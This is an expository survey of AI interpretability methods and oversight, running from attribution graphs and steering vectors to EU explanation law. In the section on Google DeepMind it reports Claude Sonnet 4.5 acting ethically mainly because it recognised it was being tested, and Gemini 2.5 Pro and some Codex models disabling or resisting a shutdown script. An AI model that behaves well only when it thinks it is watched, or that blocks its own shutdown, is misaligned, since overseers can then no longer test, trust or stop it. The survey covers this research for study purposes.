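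The researchers replace the neurons with the transcoder. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls the result a replacement model. They run a prompt through it and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They draw this as a graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. They then delete the points and arrows that contribute little, and manually group features with related meanings. In the small hospital unit from the first section, they would keep the arrow from pulse but probably delete the one from the beta-blocker, which added only 0.02 to the total.

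Two parts of the original model stay unexplained. The replacement model never matches the real activations exactly, so the graph represents the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The researchers also copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining how the model computes them.

### Changing the activations to see what happens

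So far this is a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it on the original model, researchers change some activations and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. One standard method is activation patching, which *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes as copying activations from a "clean" run into a corrupted one to find the components that restore the correct output.

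For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which is Austin, and then replace Dallas with Oakland, so that the right answer becomes Sacramento. The first run is clean and the second corrupted. The researcher needs a score, such as the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento". Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted one. The researcher repeats the corrupted run, this time copying in one group of activations from the clean run, and the score rises to 2. The share of the effect that the patch restored is:

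$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

A result of 0 would mean that the patch made no difference, and 1 that it fully restored the clean score. If a computation runs through three steps in a row, patching any one of them may restore nearly all of the clean score, so the results for the three steps can add up to more than 1. The 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that these activations perform 75% of the computation.

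### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then produced its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The output would be the same in both cases.

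The graph showed a two-step path and a shortcut alongside it. On the two-step path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate a group that the researchers labelled "say Austin".

The researchers chose the labels and groups first, then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. These are the results to expect if one part of the computation finds the state and another determines that the answer should be a capital.

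The swap is more convincing. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

Some of the checks are less independent of the graph than they look. The method holds features at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so certain effects among earlier features will match the graph whatever the original model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

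Two later papers suggest that the Texas step isn't limited to one model or one question. *ADAG* (2026) traced the Dallas question in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and changed the strength of one group of features at a time. Changing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of only 52.7%, and "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", came second with 22.1%. Changing a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer. Many other groups had labels about other states and had almost no effect, but a reader who saw only the graph might have thought they were part of the mechanism.

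*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automated method found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong.

However, researchers already expected the method to work on questions of this type. For prompts in general, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They call their published examples success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

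### Words the model might say later

The Texas step involved a word that didn't appear in the prompt or the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such words directly. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the current activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. It doesn't need a person to read examples and choose labels.

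The lens relies on an average over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer ℓ for one token, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much the second list would shift after a tiny change in the first. The researchers averaged this over positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging matters because in any single text an activation might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by the average and apply the model's usual last step, which converts the result into a ranking of words.

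When told to count to five and introspect deeply, Sonnet 4.5 simply counted to five. In the middle layers, the lens also showed words about thought and consciousness, along with "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they became the next word of the output.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activation patterns that combine a few such words. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. This is more general than the Dallas circuit, where the researchers traced how "Texas"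 led to one particular answer.

The researchers compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain. They say the two share some functions but only part of their architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. The lens is limited to concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it. The important result for explanation is that suppressing the patterns affected what the model could do, which shows that the lens identified part of the model's computation and not just a list of interesting words.

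### What a mechanistic claim commits someone to

Williams and colleagues say that a mechanistic explanation identifies parts and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. In the Dallas example, the explanation is that the Texas features help cause the answer "Austin" by acting through the "say Austin" features, and that changing the Texas features would change the answer predictably. Whether this is true doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it helpful.

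Researchers' evidence often supports weaker claims than a description of the model's computation. Joshi and colleagues sort this evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", with the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusals, a researcher can say that they contain information about refusal, but an earlier part of the network might cause both. If changing the activations also changes how often the model refuses, they have some effect on refusal. But this doesn't show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new way of tricking the model. Nor can an average over many requests show which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered.

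By these standards, a sparse autoencoder with well-chosen labels provides only the weakest kind of evidence. The Dallas swap provides a stronger kind, because the researchers changed something inside the model and got the answer they predicted. But the swap doesn't prove that the model uses the same step when a user asks about Dallas during a long conversation.

### Who has to understand it

None of this would help the nurse, but mechanistic researchers don't regard that as a failure. According to Williams and colleagues, the field aims mainly at scientific understanding for researchers and developers, not at explanations for end users. Similarly, the nurse can give a drug safely without knowing its chemistry, provided that somebody who does know it has turned it into dosing instructions.

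These explanations are still written for someone, but that person has to be very patient. Lindsey and colleagues found their raw graphs "not particularly useful" without an interactive display, which itself took some time to learn. When the method worked, a trained person could usually get the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting any follow-up experiments. The hospital's engineer might have that time.

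Kästner and Crook argue that the benefits reach well beyond such experts. They describe most explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers build separate tools for different people and situations. For example, one tool estimates which inputs mattered for an output, and another shows a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. Kästner and Crook consider these tools useful but doubt that their answers, however many, add up to an understanding of how the system works as a whole. Safety depends on how the system behaves in cases nobody has asked about yet, which these answers don't cover.

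They connect this with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which required the overseers of high-risk systems to understand the systems' capacities and limitations and be able to intervene. They also think that public trust in technology often depends on the belief that someone understands it deeply, which may currently be false for large neural networks. The last benefit they describe is scientific. A network that predicts how proteins fold may have learned something that biologists would like to know, and studying its internals could reveal it.

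The scientific benefit follows from the method's aims. The argument about safety is sound but depends on how much of the system researchers can explain, and the InceptionV1 work covered five early layers of an image classifier. The argument about trust has a gap. If people trust a system because they believe experts understand it, a partial explanation might increase their trust more than it should. Kästner and Crook accept that the work takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and they want it to complement the simpler tools.

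### Can a terabyte fit in a paragraph?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that any explanation of a large model can be both short and accurate. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

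A short explanation has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on.

Critics also consider the field's record poor. In one study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind gave work on them lower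 priority in March 2025.

Kästner and Crook had already answered part of this by pointing out that researchers look for patterns, not an account of every parameter, and that the same pattern may occur many times in one network. The curve circuit, for example, had 50,000 parameters but did something simple. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at several levels, so a mechanistic researcher doesn't have to start from the smallest parts, just as a biologist doesn't have to explain the heart atom by atom. On that view, some representation engineering could also count as mechanistic if it identified causes.

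The replies show that some of a model's behaviours may have short explanations even if the whole model doesn't. An engineer who wants to know whether a medication list affects a score needs only one such explanation. Finding explanations has also become faster since the Chinchilla study, at least for questions like the one about Dallas. But the objection about unusual cases remains strong, because the main reason for studying mechanisms was to predict a model's behaviour on untested inputs, and an explanation that covers only typical cases can't do that. Lindsey and colleagues themselves write that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Some researchers have responded by judging their methods on practical tasks instead, as described in "The view that explanations should be judged by the oversight they make possible".

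### When a feature gets a psychological name

"Texas" is a fairly safe label, but researchers often want to use more ambitious ones, such as "believes", "wants" or "intends". Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability should aim for such descriptions, since we explain people mainly by what they believe and desire. A safety researcher would also want to know what a model intends.

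Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that activations alone are too weak a basis for applying words like "belief" to a model. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a probe, a small classifier that receives only a model's activations and predicts whether the sentence the model is processing is true. But a successful probe may have detected something that often coincides with truth, such as what most people think. One well-known probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, which a detector of truth should be able to handle.

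Friedman and Duede also ask how a probe could distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for practical purposes. A person who accepts a claim may act on it in one situation and drop it when more is at stake, while a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change. Philosophers tell the two apart in people by varying the evidence and the stakes and watching what the person does. Friedman and Duede see no obvious way to do this with a probe.

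The poems in Lindsey and colleagues' paper show how much the choice of word matters when describing a model's computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Before it began the line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The researchers call this planning, and the experiment supports them if planning means that a possible ending affects the words before it. It is harder to say whether the model *intends* to write "rabbit", because the activations are compatible with either answer. Friedman and Duede discuss an argument that it doesn't, because real intentions involve commitment and the alternative rhyme continues to influence the line. They point out that people also keep a plan B in mind, and that this can affect how they carry out plan A.

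A defender can reply that the labels in most circuits are modest, and that experiments have tested some of them. When researchers replaced the Texas features with the California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so "California" was more than their interpretation. Friedman and Duede also accept that mechanistic work is worth doing. Their objection applies more to labels such as "panic" and "manipulation", which Gurnee and colleagues found in safety tests of their models. A pattern that makes a model more likely to say "panic" need not be a state of panic or have its effects.

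Williams and colleagues defend the field but largely agree about behaviour. They call it misleading to set mechanistic research against the study of behaviour, because researchers can only learn what a part does by finding out how it contributes to the system's outputs. But this weakens the original case for looking inside the model. If a label is only as good as the range of situations in which researchers have tested it, knowledge of the internals can suggest further tests but can't replace testing.

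### What a partial account leaves out

If Haiku lost the Texas step, the shortcut might still produce "Austin", though someone who knew only the two-step explanation about Dallas would expect the model to fail. The researchers found and reported both paths here, but a graph that misses a path may look just as complete. Sengupta and colleagues use the term "explanation theater" for a persuasive explanation that fails under scrutiny. They worry most about audits, where such an explanation could give people false confidence that a model is safe.

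The best protection is to report how much the explanation leaves out. Error nodes partly do this by showing where the replacement model differs from the real one. Researchers can also measure how much of an effect patching restored. In the invented patching example, a quarter of the effect was still unexplained.

A failed search for something in a model is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The Dallas swap shows that the Texas features affect the answer, and discovering another path later wouldn't change that. But Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only a very modest reason to think the model safe, because the method could easily have missed one. "Does access to a model's internals help auditors?" covers what auditors have found in practice.

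The hospital's engineer would have to be careful for the same reason. If the graph has an arrow from the medication list to the score, and suppressing that path changes the score, the engineer can tell the hospital that the model uses the list. But a missing arrow wouldn't be enough to conclude that the model ignores the list. The software may have deleted many arrows as weak as the one from the beta-blocker, and a thousand such contributions could together still move the woman up the queue.

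## The view that explanations should be judged by the oversight they make possible

Suppose the engineer finishes this work and finds that the model barely uses the medication list. The hospital still has to decide whether to retrain the model, tell nurses to disregard the score for anyone on a heart drug, or switch the model off. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how many patients the fault affects and how far down the queue it puts them, which a map of the network's circuits doesn't show.

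Proponents of the oversight view start with the decision and ask what information would improve it. An explanation of the model might help, but so might test results, a second doctor's opinion or a record of what happened last time. The philosopher Maya Krishnan made an early case for this view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that people want interpretable systems mainly as a means to something else, such as protection from discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get it.

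In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote makes a similar argument about medicine. He says a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens two purposes: ensuring that the model works beyond its original data, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Explainable AI is the usual remedy, but he also considers reliabilism, which bases confidence in a model on its record of accuracy, and interpretability by design, which means building models that people can understand from the start.

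Engineers tend to think this way already. In 2015, users found that Google's image software had labelled black people as gorillas. A researcher could have looked for the circuit responsible, or checked whether the training photographs included enough dark-skinned people. As late as 2018, Google's solution was to prevent the software from labelling anything a gorilla. This stopped the insult but neither explained the error nor removed its cause, so it was a poor solution for anyone who wanted to know what other mistakes the software would make.

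The computer scientist Stephen Casper has criticised interpretability research from this engineering standpoint. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite his argument that weak evaluation holds back progress towards practical tools. They object in particular to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. If the aim is to fix the labels, a method that finds the circuit also has to be compared with collecting more photographs.

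### What an explanation is worth

The value of an explanation for a decision is the expected cost of deciding without it minus the expected cost of deciding with it:

$$V = E[\text{cost without}] - E[\text{cost with}]$$

In an invented example, the model ranks 100 patients low, 10 of them wrongly. Without explanations, the nurses move up 4 of those 10, along with 5 of the 90 who could safely have waited. With explanations, they move up 7 of the 10 and 12 of the 90. If overlooking a sick patient is ten times as bad as moving up a patient who could wait, the total harm falls from 6 × 10 + 5 = 65 to 3 × 10 + 12 = 42, so the explanations are well worth having.

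Now suppose that a doctor sees everyone within half an hour anyway, so overlooking a sick patient is only twice as bad as an unnecessary move. With the explanations, the total harm rises from 6 × 2 + 5 = 17 to 3 × 2 + 12 = 18. The hospital would do slightly better without them, even though they are as true and clear as before. A study that counts the errors people catch but not the correct outputs they wrongly reject can therefore make an explanation look better than it is.

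### Five oversight tasks

The question of whether an explanation helps "oversight" is too vague to test, because overseers do different jobs at different times. Most of their work consists of five tasks.

| Task | Who acts | What they must learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one output | The person using it, such as the nurse | Whether this output is wrong, while there is still time to act |
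| Find a fault pattern | An engineer or auditor | Which cases the system gets wrong and what they have in common |
| Predict behaviour in new conditions | The developer, or whoever approves the system for use | Whether it will still work when the people, inputs or surroundings change |
| Investigate an incident | An investigator inside or outside the organisation | What happened, what caused it and who could have prevented it |
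| Contest a decision | The affected person and whoever reviews the complaint | Which data and criteria decided the case, and whether they were right |

The nurse may need very little explanation, such as the sentence about the woman's pulse. Sometimes a warning with no explanation would be enough. Orgad and colleagues describe methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from its activations, and a nurse could use these estimates to decide which scores to check twice. They also cite a system that used uncertainty to decide which questions to pass on to other models. It matched GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by up to 98%.

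Statistics are usually the easiest way to find a pattern of faults, but the pneumonia model is an important exception. Its predictions matched the records, so an auditor who compared them with outcomes would have found the model accurate. To see the fault, the auditor had to know how the model used asthma and why patients with asthma had survived.

Records of past outcomes don't cover new conditions. If a second hospital wants to use the triage model, and far more of its patients take heart drugs, last year's accuracy at the first hospital isn't enough to show that the model will work at the second. Mechanistic researchers have their strongest claim in such cases, though the second hospital could also test the model on its own past patients before using it on new ones.

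An investigation starts from a known harm and works back to its cause, which may lie outside the model, as when another clinic's prescription never reached the woman's record. Contesting a decision is different because the woman doesn't run the system and has no particular reason to trust the people who do. She needs reasons specific enough to dispute and an answer from someone with the power to change the decision.

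### Google DeepMind changes course

The oversight view gained prominent supporters in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. Its priority is to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and it now thinks partial understanding can be enough for that.

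The team starts each project from a practical goal, which it calls a North Star. The goal usually concerns future models, so the researchers can't test it directly. Instead, they pick a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

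Their main example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they subtract from the model's activations to weaken a concept. In its simplest form, the method takes two prompts that differ mainly in the concept and uses the difference between their activations:

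$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{no test}}, \qquad a' = a - \alpha v$$

Here *a* is the model's normal activations, *a′* is the changed activations, and α is the strength of the change. When the model's representation of being tested was weakened, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them.

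This is a good example of information that matters to a decision, because a company that believed the 0% might have released the model with too much confidence. But it isn't much of an explanation, since nobody had to know how the model recognised tests or why it behaved differently in them. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that if the vector contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, subtracting it might have *caused* the 8%. The team doesn't think this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

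The team criticizes its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder with a given sparsity could rebuild activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant in practice. The researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. They had predicted that a classifier using a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether the model knows facts about a particular person or thing.

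The team's study of shutdown resistance is an incident investigation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer after a warning that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. This looked like a model trying to preserve itself. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was simply confused by having to finish the problems *and* let itself be shut down. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini always complied. ("Can a model's written reasoning serve overseers instead?" covers how far anyone can rely on such text.)

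They stopped there, which was reasonable if they only wanted to explain what Gemini had done. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction. The explanation accounted for the Gemini incident but would have been a poor basis for predicting what other models would do.

### Would anyone have acted differently?

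Orgad and colleagues apply a similar standard to the whole field of interpretability. They call work actionable if its insights guide actions outside interpretability research, and they count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. A circuit diagram showing that the hospital's model needed retraining would not count if the hospital was going to retrain it anyway.

They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies an action. It ranges from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. *Validation* is how strong the evidence is that the action works. In the hospital example, "the medication list may deserve attention" would score low on both. "Add 500 past patients on beta-blockers to the training data" is concrete but untested. If the engineers added them and the new model ranked such patients correctly without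 getting worse at ranking others, the finding would score high on both.

In one of the validated examples, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters. This showed that people could use the concepts, which a paper that only described them and claimed they were interesting would not have shown.

Such examples are a small share of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, and may find their practical work dismissed as mere engineering. Many experiments also use small models and simple tasks. In comparisons of ways to steer language models, prompting and further training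 often did better than interpretability methods.

On this view, the criteria for a good explanation depend on what people will use it to do. If somebody wants to change a model's behaviour, the explanation should identify the parts that cause it, and changing those parts should not affect unrelated behaviour. If a doctor wants help with a diagnosis, the explanation should improve the doctor's decisions, be understandable and stay the same when the case hardly changes. Faithfulness still matters, but for the sake of what people do with the explanation. An explanation that lists pixels, for example, could be faithful but useless to a radiologist.

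The requirement that people act differently makes most sense if it applies to explanations in general use and not to each one separately. Suppose the nurse reads an explanation, finds nothing wrong and leaves the patient where she is. The explanation changed nothing for this patient, but it is still worth having if it would have led the nurse to act in other cases, which is why the calculation above used 100 patients. Orgad and colleagues ask what a kind of work makes possible, which fits this reading.

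### Separate work for users and engineers

Another proposal is to pursue two separate research programmes instead of seeking one kind of explanation for everyone. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper from February 2026, calls them "User-Sensible AI" and "Model-Centered Interpretability". The first would adapt systems to particular communities, with experts acting as intermediaries. The second would analyse a model's computation faithfully, without claiming to explain anything about the world. An analyst could then report that the pneumonia model uses asthma as a sign of lower risk, but nobody should take this as a medical finding.

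The paper also distinguishes trust, a person's confidence in a system, from reliance, the use of a system because its past results have been good. A patient who does not know how a triage model works might still sensibly rely on it if experts have tested it. A fluent explanation can lead people to trust a system even when its test results give them no reason to rely on it. The paper therefore prioritizes testing and certification by experts over explanations for users.

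The division fits most of the five tasks but causes problems when someone contests a decision. The woman needs an account that she can follow and that is true of the model that ranked her, so somebody has to apply the findings of one programme to the other. The paper includes a role for interaction, citing a review of 34 explainable systems which found that letting users and systems adapt to each other contributed most to understanding but was the approach researchers used least.

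### When the task crowds out understanding

A common complaint about the pragmatic approach is that it will gradually stop being about understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes between learning something real about a model and improving some measurement, such as how often it deceives people. Pragmatic researchers say they care about both, but Yogesh expects the measurement to take priority because it is much easier to read. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than prompting, so if they also have to beat prompting on a task, the projects that survive will be the ones that improved the measurement.

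His example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It trains a language model to translate activations into ordinary text. The researchers warn that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the translator may describe things that aren't in the activations. An overseer might read that a model was thinking about being tested when its activations contained nothing of the kind. Yogesh thinks the method could fail by both standards. That is probably too harsh, since an unreliable translation could still give an investigator an idea to test by other means, but the overseer should not treat the translation itself as evidence.

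Others object that useful discoveries are hard to plan. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replies directly to the pragmatic programme. Orgad and colleagues summarise it as a case for curiosity-driven research, because nobody yet knows which techniques will produce insights people can act on. In the forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before they had the theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the aim of full understanding more directly. He thinks researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful, and that it is too early to declare the programme a failure.

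Google DeepMind concedes much of this. It says that undirected research may well produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that members of its own team disagree about how much of it to do. But it claims the field already has plenty, because researchers enjoy it. It therefore advises researchers to explore freely for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would show whether their ideas are right. The task can be about understanding. For instance, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. They can also try to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving its user.

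The team also admits that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to sentences such as "I should lie now" could do perfectly on a test full of them and still miss a model that lies without announcing it. Something similar happened in the Sonnet 4.5 work. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, yet its behaviour didn't get any worse. A team that had aimed only to stop the mentions could have settled on one of those vectors and missed the misbehaviour that another vector revealed. Anthropic's researchers found that vector by trying things out, and they prefer to use objective tasks as a check at the end.

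The reply seems good enough for most individual projects, but it is weakest for predicting behaviour in new conditions. A proxy task measures success in conditions that researchers can create now. An overseer who has to approve a system for unfamiliar conditions needs some reason to think that the success will carry over, and often that reason has to be an understanding of why the method worked. A nurse deciding about one patient does not need that understanding, so a field that judged all its work by what the nurse needs would neglect the people who most need to understand the model.

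### Public standards and records

Some oversight doesn't require explaining the model. Suppose the hospital has a published rule that anyone over 60 with chest discomfort gets a heart tracing within ten minutes. The woman is 71 and waited an hour. The low score led to a decision that broke the rule, and she can show this with her age, her symptom and the length of her wait. An explanation based on her normal pulse can't justify the decision, however plausible it sounds.

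This approach justifies decisions against a public standard. Earlier work on justification focused on what would satisfy the user, which allowed attractive but false reasons. Here the hospital commits to certain reasons before the case arises, and anyone can compare the decision with them. The standard can be bad, but people can argue about that publicly too.

A standard helps less when it leaves the decision-maker free to choose. For example, a lender may be allowed to reject some applicants who meet its minimum conditions. If its model chooses among them by neighbourhood, a reviewer who checks only the published rules would find nothing wrong, because every refusal complies with them. To discover the problem, someone must find out what information the model used or compare refusals across many applicants.

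Records matter most when a system acts as well as advises. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files, send messages or run programs. Suppose the hospital uses one to manage appointments, and it cancels the woman's heart scan. An investigator would want to see the agent's instructions, the documents it read, every tool call and its response, who approved the cancellation, and what that person saw on screen. A clerk who saw only a booking number couldn't have known what they were approving.

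The record might show that another patient's discharge note had ended up in the woman's file, that the agent read it and requested the cancellation, and that a clerk approved the request after seeing only the booking number. The hospital could then fix the filing error and the approval process without changing the network. The record wouldn't explain why the agent gave more weight to the discharge note than to an entry from an hour later that listed the woman as on the ward. To find out, engineers would have to study the model or rerun it with the note removed.

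Investigators can only use a record of the agent's actions if someone arranged to keep one. The software that carries out the tool calls should write this record, because the agent's summary could leave out the step that went wrong. Saving the model's version and settings also helps, but running the agent again on the same files may still not reproduce the mistake, because a language model's output is usually partly random.

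### A refusal over ten euros a month

European law requires some explanations meant to help people contest decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Where it permits such decisions, Article 22(3) generally lets the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the decision's significance and likely consequences for them.

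In February 2025, the EU's highest court decided what that phrase means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of her credit standing, relying on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She went to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute later reached the courts.

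An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. That decision was final, but the court that had to enforce it didn't know what the agency should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the company assessing a person's credit to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may also be appropriate for the company to say how much different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, adds that a detailed description of every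 step would fail for the same reason. CDBF reads the judgment as recognising a genuine right to an explanation, which exists so that people can express their view and challenge the decision.

An invented scoring rule shows why the formula alone is of little use:

$$S = 50 + 3y - 8m$$

Here *y* is the number of years a customer has lived at their address and *m* is the number of missed payments. A customer needs a score of 60 to pass. Suppose the company refuses a customer who has lived in her flat for six years and never missed a payment. If the agency sends her only this formula, she calculates a score of 68 and cannot tell why the company refused her. If the agency instead tells her that it recorded two years at her address, that this gave her 56, and that four years would have given her 62, she can see the mistake and send in her lease.

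A real formula would have many more terms and might be a neural network, in which case she couldn't do the sum. The court's suggestion about different data, like the answer the nurse received about the pulse, gives the person something to check without requiring them to follow the computation. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of some other procedure. To support oversight, an explanation has to be both understandable and true of the system, which is more than either user-centred or mechanistic researchers usually ask for.

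It could still fall short in a case like CK's. If the agency gave her a good score and the phone company refused her anyway, even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the refusal. She would also need to know how the phone company used the score, for example whether it set an unusually high threshold.

The Dun & Bradstreet case also concerned trade secrets. An Austrian provision, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies as Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, generally excluded access if it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore examine the formula while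 the customer receives only the parts she needs.

### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. In the hospital, a nurse considers the score and decides, so the woman probably couldn't rely on the right. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more of these cases. It places duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include systems for emergency patient triage and for assessing creditworthiness.

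Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe technical means of explaining the output only "where applicable", so a provider could comply without giving a faithful explanation of each score. A clear statement that the model performs poorly for patients on beta-blockers might be more useful to the hospital than such an explanation.

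Article 14 describes oversight largely by what people must be able to do, which is to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It is easy to give the nurse an override button, but the nurse may not use it at the right moments, a problem covered in "Do explanations help people notice when a system is wrong?" Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, is the part of the Act that would help most after an incident.

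Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a system in Annex III, which covers most but not all kinds listed there, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a patient whom a nurse ranked with the model's help could qualify. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

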